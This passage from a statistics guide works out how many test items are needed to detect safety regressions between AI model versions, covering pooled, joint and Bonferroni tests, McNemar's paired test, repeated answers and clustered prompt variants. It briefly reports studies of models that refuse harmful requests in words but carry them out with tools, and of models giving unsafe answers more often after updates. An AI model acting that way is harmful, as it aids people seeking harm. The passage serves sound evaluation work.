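The joint test has two obvious competitors. The evaluator can ignore the categories and compare the overall rates, or can run ten separate tests with a stricter significance level. To compare them fairly, suppose every category has the same number of items and the same variance, and ask how large the total λ across the ten categories has to be for 80% power. (Real categories are less tidy. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, mean safety scores for self-harm and for privacy and impersonation differed by 0.55, and categories with different violation rates have different variances.)

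Pooling amounts to adding the ten statistics and dividing by √10, so that the result again has variance 1. The pooled statistic's noncentrality is (μ₁ + … + μ₁₀)²/10, which has to reach 7.85 with one degree of freedom. If every category has shifted by the same μ, the noncentrality is 10μ², which equals the total λ, so a total of 7.85 is enough. If only one category has shifted, it is μ²/10, a tenth of the total λ, so the total has to be 78.5.

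The joint test needs 16.2 in either case, since only the total affects it.

For the separate tests, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so each of the ten categories is tested at 0.5%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% and raises the cutoff from 1.960 to 2.807. If one category has regressed, 80% power requires a μ of 2.807 + 0.842 = 3.649 in that category, so λ is 13.3. If all ten have regressed equally, only one test has to detect a regression. Each test can then miss with probability 0.851, because 0.851¹⁰ is 0.20. The power per test is therefore 14.9%, which requires a μ of 1.765 and a λ of 3.11 in each category, or a total λ of 31.1.

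The same calculations cover the cases in between:

| Categories with an equal rise | Pooled test | Joint test | Ten Bonferroni tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5 | 16.2 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 39.2 | 16.2 | 17.3 |
| 3 | 26.2 | 16.2 | 20.2 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 16.2 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 7.85 | 16.2 | 31.1 |

The best test depends on how many categories the evaluator expects the harm to affect. Separate tests need the fewest items if the harm is in one category, pooling needs the fewest if it is in at least half of them, and the joint test needs the fewest in the narrow range between. The joint test never needs many more items than the best test when few categories have changed, but it needs about twice the minimum when all of them have.

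At the running example's rates, each unit of λ takes about 488 items per version. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% in every category therefore takes 3,827 items in total with the pooled test, about 7,920 with the joint test and 15,200 with separate tests. If the rate rises this much in only one category, the separate tests need 6,490 items in that category. The evaluator doesn't know in advance which category it will be, so all ten need that many, or 64,900 per version. The pooled test would need about 380,000, because the overall rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point.

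If the overall rise is instead held at one percentage point and all of it comes from one category, that category's rate goes from 2% to 12%. Detecting the rise with separate tests then takes about 174 items per category, or 1,740 in total, which is less than half of what the pooled test needs. Harm concentrated in one category takes many items to detect when it is small and fewer as it grows, but pooling is the wrong method in either case.

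The gaps between the joint test and Bonferroni tests widen as the number of categories, p, grows. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) shows that, for large p, the shift in a single category must grow like the fourth root of p for the joint test to detect it, but only like √(2 log p) for a test of the largest statistic alone, which is in effect a Bonferroni test. With 100 categories and a regression in one, the joint test needs a λ of about 41 and Bonferroni tests need 18.7. *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) similarly finds that, for counts, the chi-squared test suits many small effects and Bonferroni's method suits a few large ones.

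Arias-Castro and colleagues also found a range in which neither method is optimal. With 1,000 categories, that range is very roughly 6 to 30 affected categories. They recommend "higher criticism", an idea from the statistician John Tukey that Donoho and Jin developed in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*. It counts how many statistics exceed each possible threshold and finds the threshold where the count is most surprising. There is little reason to use it with ten categories, but it might be worthwhile for an evaluator with hundreds of narrow policy rules.

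### Where regressions actually fall

The pooled test assumes, in effect, that all categories move together. Developers' reports suggest that they often don't. In a 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model, Anthropic reports that the model performed much like earlier ones on usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, but with some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm. This pattern is close to the top row of the table, where pooling does worst.

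Specific subjects can also account for most of the gap between two models on a capability test. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects, and found this in two of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking.

The changes after a safety update might be broader, for instance if the developer has made the model more willing to answer everything. Anthropic found that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was slightly more likely than its recent predecessors to respond badly to a harmful request made in a single message. A change like that could be spread over many kinds of harm, and pooling would then be the better choice.

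An evaluator who can't say whether an even rise or a rise in one category is more likely can test for both by splitting the significance level, giving 2.5% to the pooled test and 2.5% to the ten separate tests together. Detecting an even rise then requires a λ of at most 9.5 instead of 7.85 (up to 21% more items), and detecting a rise in one category requires at most 14.9 instead of 13.3 (up to 12% more). The joint test still does better when two to four categories have changed.

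### Correcting for several tests

Without a correction for multiple testing, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. The correction reduces that chance but raises the number of items needed.

*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) compared trained models on ten agent scenarios, with a separate test for each that it labels as uncorrected. In a scenario about a payroll deduction, two models had rates of 4.1% and 9.3%, with a p-value of 0.016 (the chance of a difference at least this large if the true rates were equal). The difference is significant at the 5% level but not at 0.5%, the level corrected for ten tests. The percentages match 11 and 25 out of 270 answers per model, which gives a Pearson statistic of 5.83. If the true difference were that large, a repeat of the test would have about 68% power at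 the 5% level and 35% at the corrected level. For its pooled result, the study used a paired t test on the ten scenario differences, because ten prompts do not amount to 2,460 independent observations.

The correction for multiple comparisons has to be used when planning the sample size as well as in the analysis. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether models that refuse harmful requests in words also refuse to carry them out with tools, lowered its significance level to about 0.28% to account for 18 planned comparisons. It reports a minimum detectable difference of 10 to 13 percentage points, with about 252 results per model and condition. For that sample size and rates near 50%, the formula gives 12.5 points at the ordinary 5% level but 17 at the corrected level.

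The number of items needed grows slowly with the number of tests. Ten tests need 1.7 times as many items as one, and Kotawala calculates that 40 need 2.11 times as many. In that study of public leaderboards, 11 of 40 comparisons had too few items for 80% power at the observed gap. The correction raised this only to 14, because most of the other gaps were large. Holm's method does at least as well without needing more items. It applies the Bonferroni level to the smallest p-value and a slightly more lenient level to each one after it, stopping at the first result that is not significant. These corrections cover tests made together on one release, and testing successive releases adds further false alarms.

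### When an improvement sets off the alarm

*Hypothesis Testing, Power, Sample Size and Confidence Intervals (Part 2)*, a set of lecture slides, points out that squaring a difference removes its sign. A category that falls from 3% to 2% therefore adds as much to λ as one that rises from 2% to 3%. A model that became much safer on hate speech and stayed the same on everything else could fail a joint test, and an evaluator who treats every significant result as a regression would delay the release of a better model.

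Pooling has the opposite weakness. If self-harm gets worse by two points and hate speech gets better by two, the overall rate doesn't change, and the pooled test has at most a 5% chance of raising an alarm, however many items it uses. Slud describes a related problem in a test for a rising trend across ordered groups. If the only real change is a rise in the lowest group, the test's power is below its significance level.

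One remedy is to count only the rises, by squaring the positive z values and setting the negative ones to zero. When nothing has changed, each category has an even chance of contributing, so the null distribution is a mixture of chi-squared distributions with zero to ten degrees of freedom. The 5% cutoff falls from 18.3 to about 11.8. Separate tests can also be one-sided, which lowers the λ needed for a regression in one category from 13.3 to 11.7. With either method, an improvement in one kind of harm cannot cancel a regression in another, as it can with pooling.

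## Pass or fail results when both versions answer the same items

Pearson's test assumes that the two versions' results are independent, which is reasonable when each version answers its own set of items. When both answer the same items, a prompt that defeats the old version will often defeat the new one too. Ignoring this correlation overstates the noise in the difference between the versions, so the evaluator misses regressions that the data could have revealed. In 1947 Quinn McNemar published a test for paired pass or fail results that accounts for the pairing by using only the flips, the items that one version passes and the other fails.

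### Why only flips matter

The new version's count of unsafe answers minus the old version's equals b − c, where b is the number of newly unsafe items and c is the number of newly safe ones. Items on which the versions agree don't affect this difference.

If the two violation rates are equal, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other. So b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin, with mean (b + c)/2 and standard deviation √(b + c)/2. Measuring the distance of b from its mean in standard deviations gives

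z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

McNemar's statistic is the square of this, (b − c)²/(b + c). When nothing has changed, it has approximately a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. With 1,000 items, the running example gives 18 newly unsafe and 8 newly safe items on average. At those counts, the statistic is 100/26 = 3.85, barely above the cutoff of 3.84.

The same net change can be strong or weak evidence of a regression, depending on how many items changed result in either direction. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compared whether seven models refused the same requests with and without access to tools. On one test set, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 107 requests only without tools and 54 only with them. On another, Kimi-K2.5 refused 236 only without tools and 192 only with them. The net losses of 53 and 44 refusals are similar, but McNemar's statistic is 17.4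 for Claude and only 4.5 for Kimi, which had far more changes in both directions.

The test works equally well for two unrelated models. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) used it to compare how often models produced malicious code in response to the same prompts. Gemini-2.5-Pro was safer on 216 prompts and GPT-5 on 91, which gives a test statistic of 50.9.

### From the flip rate to the number of items

As with Pearson's test, the noncentrality is the value of the statistic at the average counts. On average b − c is nΔ, and b + c is n times the flip rate, so

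λ = nΔ² / flip rate

Düvel and Kopiez (2022) describe the same calculation in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, for experiments such as one in which listeners tried to tell real guitar amplifiers from digital imitations. They credit the calculation to Bennett and Underwood. Their expression for λ is more complicated but simplifies to this one.

Setting λ to 7.85 and solving for n gives

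n = 7.85 × flip rate / Δ²

The running example needs 7.85 × 0.026 / 0.0001 = 2,041 shared items, compared with 3,827 items per version when the versions answer separate sets. As before, 1,000 shared items give about 50% power.

The simplest formula gave 2,033 items because it used the variance that applies when the rise is real, which is the flip rate minus Δ². McNemar's test divides by the number of flips alone, which corresponds to the variance when nothing has changed. Miettinen's formula, as Düvel and Kopiez present it, in effect treats the number of flips as fixed and gives 1,948. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* (Stark, Hesse and colleagues, 2022) uses a version that allows for chance variation in that number and gives 1,971. Düvel and Kopiez advise planning for the larger figure. These figures all lie within 5% of one another, and few evaluators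 can guess the flip rate that accurately.

We can also count flips instead of items. If q is the share of flips that are newly unsafe, then λ equals the number of flips times (2q − 1)². In the running example q is 69%, so the test needs about 53 flips, however many items it takes to find them. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) stresses that q, not Δ, directly determines the test's power. A one-point rise is much easier to detect when nearly every flip is newly unsafe than when the flips are almost evenly split.

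A non-significant result based on few flips is therefore weak evidence that two versions are equally safe. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) compared unsafe actions by two systems that store memories for AI agents. The systems differed on only 17 of 81 matched cases, split 10 to 7. The split would have had to be at least 13 to 4 to be significant, so the paper concludes only that the systems do not differ grossly.

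### How much pairing saves

The saving depends on how often the two versions fail on the same items. In the running example, 1.2% of items get an unsafe answer from both versions. If their failures were unrelated, the figure would be 0.06%, which is 2% of 3%. The correlation ρ between the two versions' results summarises this overlap and is 0.48 here. In the next table, the violation rates stay at 2% and 3% and only the overlap varies.

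| Unsafe in both versions | Flip rate | Correlation ρ | Shared items for 80% power | Flips, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.81 | 785 | 8 |
| 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.64 | 1,413 | 25 |
| 1.2% | 2.6% | 0.48 | 2,041 | 53 |
| 0.6% | 3.8% | 0.23 | 2,983 | 113 |
| 0.06% | 4.88% | 0 | 3,831 | 187 |

The top and bottom rows are the limits Stark and colleagues give for the flip rate. The rate can't be smaller than Δ, and it can't exceed the bottom figure unless the versions tend to fail on different items. The correlation can't reach 1, because two versions with different violation rates must have different results on some items. The 785 items are only a rough guide, since eight flips are too few for the normal approximation.

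Even with no correlation, sharing items halves the number that someone has to write, though not the number of answers to grade.

The evaluator has to guess the flip rate before the test. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of statistical power in language research, predicted the overlap between two models from the baseline model's accuracy and the accuracy gap between the two. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks, the prediction explained about 97% of the variation in overlap. An evaluator with records from past releases could fit the same kind of statistical model to violation rates.

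Stark and colleagues suggest correcting the guess partway through. The evaluator starts with the smallest possible number of items, 785 here, and counts the flips without looking at their direction. If 20 items have flipped, the flip rate is about 2.5% and the total number of items becomes 2,000. In their simulations, this count did not raise the false alarm rate, because the total number of flips doesn't show which version is doing better. The method requires someone to hide the direction of the flips from whoever decides the final number of items.

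When the two rates are close, pairing divides the number of items per version by roughly 1/(1 − ρ). Kotawala checked this on public results for five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, comparing every pair on four knowledge and reasoning tests, for 40 comparisons in total. Pairing cut the required items by a median factor of 2.15. The middle half of the factors ranged from 1.60 to 2.75, and the full range was 1.33 to 5.39. No factor differed from 1/(1 − ρ) by more than 0.062.

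The correlation between two models' results can affect the number of questions needed more than the difference in their accuracy does. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found two pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking with almost the same difference in accuracy, 0.10 and 0.08 percentage points. The first pair's results had a correlation of 0.99 and differed on only 52 of 12,032 questions, so confirming the gap would take about 34,000 questions. The second pair's results had a correlation of 0.49 and differed on 2,888 questions, so confirming the gap would take about 2.7 million. Results from successive versions of one model are probably more correlated than results from different developers' models, but an update that retrains the model's refusals could reduce that correlation.

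Multiplying an unpaired sample size by 1 − ρ gives the right number of shared items only if the unpaired formula counts the variance of both versions. In Kotawala's example, with rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation (ρ) of 0.30, the correct number is 1,028 shared items. Using a formula that counts only one version's variance gives 515, which is enough for about 50% power.

### How leaderboards measure up

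Of the 40 comparisons, 11 had too few questions for 80% power to detect the gap shown on the leaderboard. These were all seven comparisons with gaps of two points or less and four of the ten with gaps between two and five points. Every comparison with a larger gap had enough questions.

This count of 11 is less alarming than it seems, because it treats each observed gap as the true gap. Under that assumption, a comparison has enough questions exactly when its z statistic is at least 2.80, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. The 11 comparisons are therefore the ones that fail a significance test much stricter than the usual 0.05 threshold. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, only Gemma-7B was right on 295 questions and only Llama-3-8B was right on 249. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049, but detecting a true gap of that size with 80% power would take about 20,000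 questions, twice as many as HellaSwag has. An evaluator planning a safety test should choose Δ based on how large a regression would matter, not on the gap observed in an earlier comparison.

Kotawala also tested whether the formula gives the intended power. For three pairs of models with gaps of 6.3 to 10.1 points, Kotawala drew the prescribed number of questions from the real results with replacement, ran McNemar's test, and repeated this 1,000 times. The test detected the gap in 79.6% to 82.7% of the trials. With a fifth fewer questions, it detected the gap in 69% to 72%, and with a fifth more, in 88% to 89%. The formula works when its inputs are right and there are many flips. However, these trials used the observed gap and correlation as the true values, so they don't test what happens when an evaluator guesses those values badly. They also didn't include any gaps near one point.

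### Detecting small losses in a cheaper model

Kübler and colleagues apply McNemar's test to changes that make a model cheaper to run, such as quantization, which stores the model's numbers with less precision. But some answers change even when the model is the same. Computers round their results, so doing the same calculation in a different order, on different hardware or alongside other requests can alter an answer.

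Kübler and colleagues reran Llama-3.1 8B on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. A plain rerun flipped 1.3% of results, nearly all of them on mathematics questions. Changing the serving software or the number or type of processors flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. In every case, the flips were split close to evenly between pass to fail and fail to pass.

The flip rate alone is therefore a poor indicator of a regression. Earlier work by Dutta and colleagues treated a flip rate of 5% or more as a sign that a model had changed. One quantized version flipped 8.7% of results, but 1,095 went from right to wrong and 1,106 from wrong to right, so there was no sign that it was less accurate.

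Their test looks only at the direction of the flips. It takes the number that went from right to wrong and calculates the exact probability of at least that many heads in the same number of fair coin tosses. This one-sided p-value needs no normal approximation. For planning, they do use the approximation, which in the notation used here gives

power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − Δ√(n / flip rate))

The term Δ√(n / flip rate) is the square root of λ. In the running example, 1,000 items give 62% power with this one-sided test, and 80% power requires 1,608 items.

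The formula also shows that the number of items needed to detect a drop of a given size depends on the flip rate. Kübler and colleagues ask how many items are needed to detect a drop of 0.2 percentage points with 95% power, and say there is no general answer. The formula gives about 35,000 items at the flip rate of a plain rerun, and about 244,000 at 9%, the flip rate of one of the quantized versions.

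Whether to use an exact test is open to dispute. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several two-sided versions of the test on sets of up to 100 pairs. The exact test's false alarm rate stayed far below 5%, which reduces its power. They prefer the "mid-p" version, which subtracts half the probability of the observed split from the one-sided p-value before doubling it. In one set of cases, 80% power required 49 pairs with the exact test, 43 with mid-p and 42 with the ordinary McNemar test. With 18 newly unsafe items and 8 newly safe ones, the two-sided p-value is 0.050 by the ordinary test, 0.052 by mid-p and 0.076 by the exact test. The p-values get closer as the number of flips grows, and Kübler and colleagues mostly had hundreds of flips.

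Their clearest example is a version of Llama-3.1 8B that stores its working memory of the text in 8-bit numbers. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points, with 1,241 results going from right to wrong and 1,042 from wrong to right. Treating the two scores as independent puts the drop at 1.8 standard errors, below the two-sided cutoff, while McNemar's test gives a z of 4.2, well above it.

The paper's headline result is weaker. Kübler and colleagues say their tests allow even drops of 0.3% to be "confidently attributed" to real degradation, based on the same change to the larger Llama-3.3 70B. In that comparison, 453 of 20,282 results went from right to wrong and 395 went from wrong to right. The one-sided p-value is 0.025, so a two-sided test would have fallen just short of significance. This was also one of 13 altered versions in the study. If the true drop were the same size as the observed one, a one-sided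 test with this many items would detect it only about 64% of the time.

### Combining several benchmarks

With six benchmarks, Kübler and colleagues face the same choice as an evaluator with ten kinds of harm, and they offer three ways to combine the flips:

- The pooled test adds up the flips from all benchmarks and runs a single McNemar test.
- The "max drop" test computes z for each benchmark and takes the largest. To find out how large it would be by chance, it simulates fair coin tosses with the same number of flips per benchmark.
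- Fisher's method adds up −2 ln p over the benchmarks, where p is each benchmark's one-sided p-value, and compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per benchmark.

They simulated up to 20 benchmarks with 500 to 10,000 questions each. The pooled test was the most powerful when every benchmark had degraded, and the max drop test was the most powerful when only one had. Fisher's method fell in between. This matches the pattern for pooled, separate and joint tests across kinds of harm. Unlike with the joint test that uses squared differences, improvements barely affect Fisher's method, because a benchmark on which the model improved has a p-value near 1 and adds almost nothing to the sum.

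The overall accuracy of an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B fell by only 0.11 points, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 17 answers changed from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The max drop test and Fisher's method both gave p-values of about 0.013.

Kübler and colleagues flag a version if any of the three tests is significant at 5%. That rule can raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%, although the rate was usually lower in their simulations. The max drop test and Fisher's method also depend on how the evaluator divides the items. Splitting one benchmark into five changes their p-values but not the pooled test's.

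### Leaving out items that never flip

Items on which both versions agree don't affect McNemar's statistic. If an evaluator could identify in advance the 53 items out of 2,041 whose results differ between versions, running only those would give the same statistic with under 3% of the items. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip.

To find such items, they ran Llama-3.1 8B ten times on each of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the set by 43%, to 6,807 questions. (They also count 5,604 questions that never varied, which would leave 6,428, so one of the figures must be wrong.) The remaining questions contained 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit quantization and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit working memory. If the lost flips were split between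 right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right in the same proportion as the rest, a test with 80% power on the full set would have about 75% on the shorter one.

Screening with ten runs of the full set takes 120,320 answers. Each later run needs 5,225 fewer answers, so screening reduces the total only after about 23 later runs. It makes sense for a developer who tests many variants of one model, but less sense for one who tests a single release.

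Dropping items also changes what the violation rate measures. In the running example of 10,000 items, removing 8,000 of the 9,620 that both versions answer safely raises the old version's rate from 2% to 10%, the new version's from 3% to 15%, and Δ from one point to five, while McNemar's statistic stays the same. The shorter set still shows that the new version is worse, and by what ratio, but 15% no longer estimates how often the new version would fail in the original population. Dividing each version's number of unsafe answers by the original 10,000 restores the correct rates, provided that the discarded items contain no unsafe answers.

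That condition is hard to guarantee in safety work, and breaking it can hide a regression. If the old version always gives the same result on an item, that item can only flip to the opposite result. A hard accuracy benchmark has many items that the old version always gets right and many that it always gets wrong, so the flips lost from each group may roughly cancel. But an old version that answers 98% of items safely has very few items that it always fails. Almost all the discarded items are ones that it always answered safely, and any flips among them are newly unsafe.

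Suppose the old version had answered a third of the newly unsafe items in the running example safely ten times out of ten. Dropping those items leaves 1.2% of the original set newly unsafe and 0.8% newly safe, and power falls from 80% to about 25%. The missing flips may also be the most worrying, because the old version reliably handled those requests well.

Quantization mostly disturbs answers that were already uncertain, so screening by random variation suits it fairly well, but retraining can change previously stable behaviour. An evaluator who wants a shorter test of a retrained model can keep a random tenth of the stable items and count each flip among them ten times. This gives an unbiased estimate of Δ for the full set, but the heavier weights add variance. McNemar's formula also no longer applies, so the evaluator has to calculate the standard error from the weighted results.

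## Repeated answers and groups of related items

McNemar's test and the paired t test both assume that every item is a separate draw from the population. Evaluators often break this assumption by giving a model the same prompt several times, because its answers vary, or by writing several variants of one request, because variants take less work than new requests. Both practices produce more answers, but ten answers to one prompt carry less evidence about the population than single answers to ten unrelated prompts, and the evaluator has to work out how much less.

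### Differences between items and differences between answers

Each model version has some probability of answering a given item unsafely. The observed difference between versions varies from item to item because this probability may have changed more on some items than on others, and because each answer depends partly on chance.

Write ω² for the variance, across items, of the change in probability. This is the item variance. Write σ²_old and σ²_new for the variance of each version's answers to a single item, averaged over items. These are the answer variances. If each version answers every item K times and the evaluator averages the K results, Miller's formula for the number of items is

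n = 7.85 × (ω² + (σ²_old + σ²_new) / K) / Δ²

Repeating the answers shrinks only the second part of the variance. However large K becomes, ω² remains.

In the running example, suppose 5% of items are risky, the old version answers each of them unsafely 40% of the time and the new version 60% of the time, and both versions are always safe on the rest. The violation rates are then 2% and 3%. Both versions fail together on 5% × 0.4 × 0.6 = 1.2% of items, so 1.8% of items flip from safe to unsafe and 0.8% flip the other way, as in the original table. The item variance is 0.0019 and the two answer variances are 0.012 each, for the same total of 0.0259 as before.

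| Answers per item from each version | Variance per item | Items needed | Answers to grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0259 | 2,033 | 4,066 |
| 2 | 0.0139 | 1,091 | 4,364 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 526 | 5,260 |
| 10 | 0.0043 | 338 | 6,760 |
| Unlimited | 0.0019 | 150 | Unlimited |

Collecting ten answers per item cuts the number of items needed by a factor of six but raises the number of answers to grade by two thirds. This is worthwhile when items are hard to write and answers are easy to produce and grade. The lower rows somewhat understate the number of items needed, because all the evidence comes from the risky items, and a set of 338 contains only about 17 of them.

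The same table of flips could also arise if each version always gave the same answer to the same prompt. Then 1.8% of items would be newly unsafe on every run and 0.8% newly safe. The whole 0.0259 would be item variance, and repeating the answers would not reduce it. One run of each version can't distinguish this case from the previous one, but a second run of the same version can. The share of items that flip between two runs of one version is twice its answer variance, so it would be 2.4% in the previous case and zero in this one.

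Miller's example has 198 items, an item variance of 1/9 and answer variances of 1/6. Going from one answer per item to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from about 13 percentage points to about 7.5. Unlimited answers per item would lower it only to 6.6. With one answer to each of 1,980 different items, which is the same total as ten answers to each of 198, the minimum detectable difference would be 4.2 points.

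The 1/9 in this example seems to be an error. Miller derives it from two models whose probabilities of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, but those assumptions give 1/12. With 1/12, the example's drop in the minimum detectable difference is from 12.9 points to 6.8, and the number of questions needed to detect a three-point difference is 727, not Miller's 969.

When each item has several answers, the evaluator should average them and run a paired t test on the item averages. Miller warns against treating each answer as a separate item, because answers to the same question are not independent.

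### How much of the noise comes from the answers

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang of Meta measured the variance due to randomness in answers and the variance due to differences between items, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons, randomness in answers usually contributed more. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to items was typically less than half that due to answers, so answers accounted for over 80% of the variance.

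The imbalance was even greater for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the standard error due to items was about a sixth of that due to answers. The same tasks are hard for closely related models, so pairing removes most of the item variance. Successive versions of one model probably resemble these two runs more than they resemble unrelated models. An update that retrains refusals on a few topics would be an exception, because it changes the probabilities a lot on some items and hardly at all on others.

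Wang also worked out what this means for HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. For typical models, a difference has to reach about 11 points to be significant if the evaluator uses neither pairing nor averaging. Either method alone lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4. A test has only 50% power to detect a true difference equal to its threshold. For 80% power, the true difference has to be 1.43 times as large, or roughly 3 to 6 points with both methods.

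The same study offers a rule of thumb: with one answer per version, the variance of a paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. At the running example's average violation rate of 2.5%, the rule gives a variance of 0.0244 and a requirement of about 1,910 items, about 6% fewer than the simple formula's 2,033. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because the running example is invented and all of Wang's measurements come from tests of correctness. Unsafe answers are much rarer than wrong ones and may not follow the same pattern, so the rule still needs to be checked on safety tests.

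An evaluator can check this with a pilot that collects several answers per item, but the variance of the item averages will overstate the item variance because it still includes part of the answer variance. With five answers per item, that part is a fifth, and in the running example the averages have a variance of 0.0067, three and a half times the true item variance. Adding items doesn't remove this error. On MATH500, Wang found that an uncorrected estimate from five answers per problem was still off by about 70% with 2,000 resampled problems. To correct for this, the evaluator can estimate the answer variance from the spread within items and subtract a fifth of it from the variance of the averages. This correction matters only for predicting the effect of a different K. For a test that uses five answers per item, 0.0067 is the right variance.

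### Lowering the temperature does not help

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, doesn't necessarily reduce the total variance. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that the total was about the same at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2. Most of it came from randomness in the answers at 0.8 and from differences between items at 0.2. Repeating each item can't reduce the variance that comes from differences between items.

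Miller advises against it for this reason and because it can bias the result. At a temperature of zero, a model always chooses its most probable next word. Suppose a single word decides whether an answer is safe. On the risky items, the old version, which is unsafe 40% of the time, would always be safe, and the new version, which is unsafe 60% of the time, would always be unsafe. The measured violation rates would be 0% and 5% instead of 2% and 3%. If the probabilities on those items had risen from 20% to 40%, both versions would have scored 0% and the test would have missed the regression. The test should use the same temperature that users will get.

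### Variants of the same request

Ten paraphrases of one request are distinct but closely related items. If an update makes the new version more likely to explain how to pick a lock, the increase will probably appear under most wordings. Such a group of related items is a cluster. The intraclass correlation, r, is the share of the variance in results that lies between clusters. In a comparison of two versions, the relevant results are the paired differences, which are the differences between the two versions' results on the same item.

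Suppose a cluster has m items, each with a paired difference of variance σ², so that two differences from the same cluster have covariance rσ². The variance of their sum includes m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the cluster's average:

(σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The first factor is the variance that m independent items would give. The second is the design effect, which is how many times clustering multiplies the variance and therefore the number of items needed. The design effect is 1 when r is 0 and rises to m when r is 1, where the whole cluster gives only as much information as one item.

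The running example needs about 2,040 independent items by McNemar's formula. With ten variants of each request and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the evaluator needs about 3,880 items, made from 388 requests.

| Variants per request | Design effect | Requests needed | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2,041 | 2,041 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1,123 | 2,246 |
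| 5 | 1.4 | 572 | 2,860 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 388 | 3,880 |
| 50 | 5.9 | 241 | 12,050 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 223 | 22,300 |

The first few variants greatly reduce the number of requests needed, but later ones barely reduce it. Dividing the number of items by m gives the number of requests, which is 2,040 × r + 2,040 × (1 − r) / m. As m grows, the second term approaches zero but the first stays at 204, so no number of variants can bring the requirement below about 204 requests.

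Medical researchers meet the same limit when they assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. In *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) give a quick check for it: the number of clusters in each arm must exceed the sample size for independent patients multiplied by the intraclass correlation. Their example is a trial of support workers for new mothers in a region with 40 teams of midwives, 20 per arm. Detecting a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50% with 80% power would take 385 independent women per arm. If the intraclass correlation is 0.005, the trial needs more than 1.9 teams per arm, so 20 teams are sufficient, with 22 women from each. If it is 0.07, the trial needs 27 teams per arm, so with only 20 it can't reach 80% power, however many women each team recruits.

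An evaluator with a limited number of requests can also use the check in reverse, to find the smallest rise they could reliably detect. In the running example, with 100 requests and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, that rise is about 1.4 points, regardless of the number of variants.

The same formula applies to repeated answers, because K answers to one prompt form a cluster of K identical items. The intraclass correlation is the item variance divided by the total variance. For the risky items above, this correlation is 0.0019/0.0259, or 0.073. Multiplying it by 2,033 gives the floor of about 150 items.

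An evaluator who ignores clusters will use too few items and get more false alarms. Suppose someone turns 204 requests into 2,040 items and tests them as if they were independent. If the update made some requests riskier and others safer, with no change overall, the true standard error would be 1.38 times the calculated one, and the false alarm rate would be about 15% instead of 5%. A test that accounted for the clusters would keep the rate at 5% but would have only about a 53% chance of detecting a one-point rise.

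Unequal cluster sizes further increase the number of items needed, because the largest clusters dominate the average. Hemming and colleagues adjust the design effect for this by multiplying the average cluster size by 1 + cv², where cv is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. If requests average ten variants each, with a standard deviation of five, the design effect rises from 1.9 to 2.15 and the floor rises from 204 requests to 255.

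### Why the degrees of freedom come from the clusters

The simplest correct analysis averages the paired differences within each cluster and runs a t test on the averages. This reduces the data to one independent observation per cluster (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015, *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*).

With k clusters of equal size, the test statistic is the mean of the k averages divided by their standard deviation over √k. This is the paired t statistic again, with clusters in the place of items. It follows a noncentral t distribution with

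μ = Δ√k / σ_c and ν = k − 1

where σ_c is the standard deviation of the cluster averages. The degrees of freedom measure how much information the evaluator has about σ_c. That information comes from how far the k averages spread around their mean, so k averages supply k − 1 independent deviations. More variants make each average steadier, but they don't show how much one request differs from another.

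Using the noncentral t distribution hardly matters with 388 requests, since it raises the number needed by only the usual two, to 390. With 30 requests, the cutoff is 2.045, as before, but an evaluator who wrongly counted six variants of each request as 180 separate items would use 1.973.

Medical trials usually compare two separate sets of clusters, so their degrees of freedom differ slightly. *Planning a cluster randomized trial with unequal cluster sizes* uses 2(g − 1) for g clusters per group. Rutterford and colleagues give formulas that keep the normal cutoff and add one cluster to each group, which has nearly the same effect.

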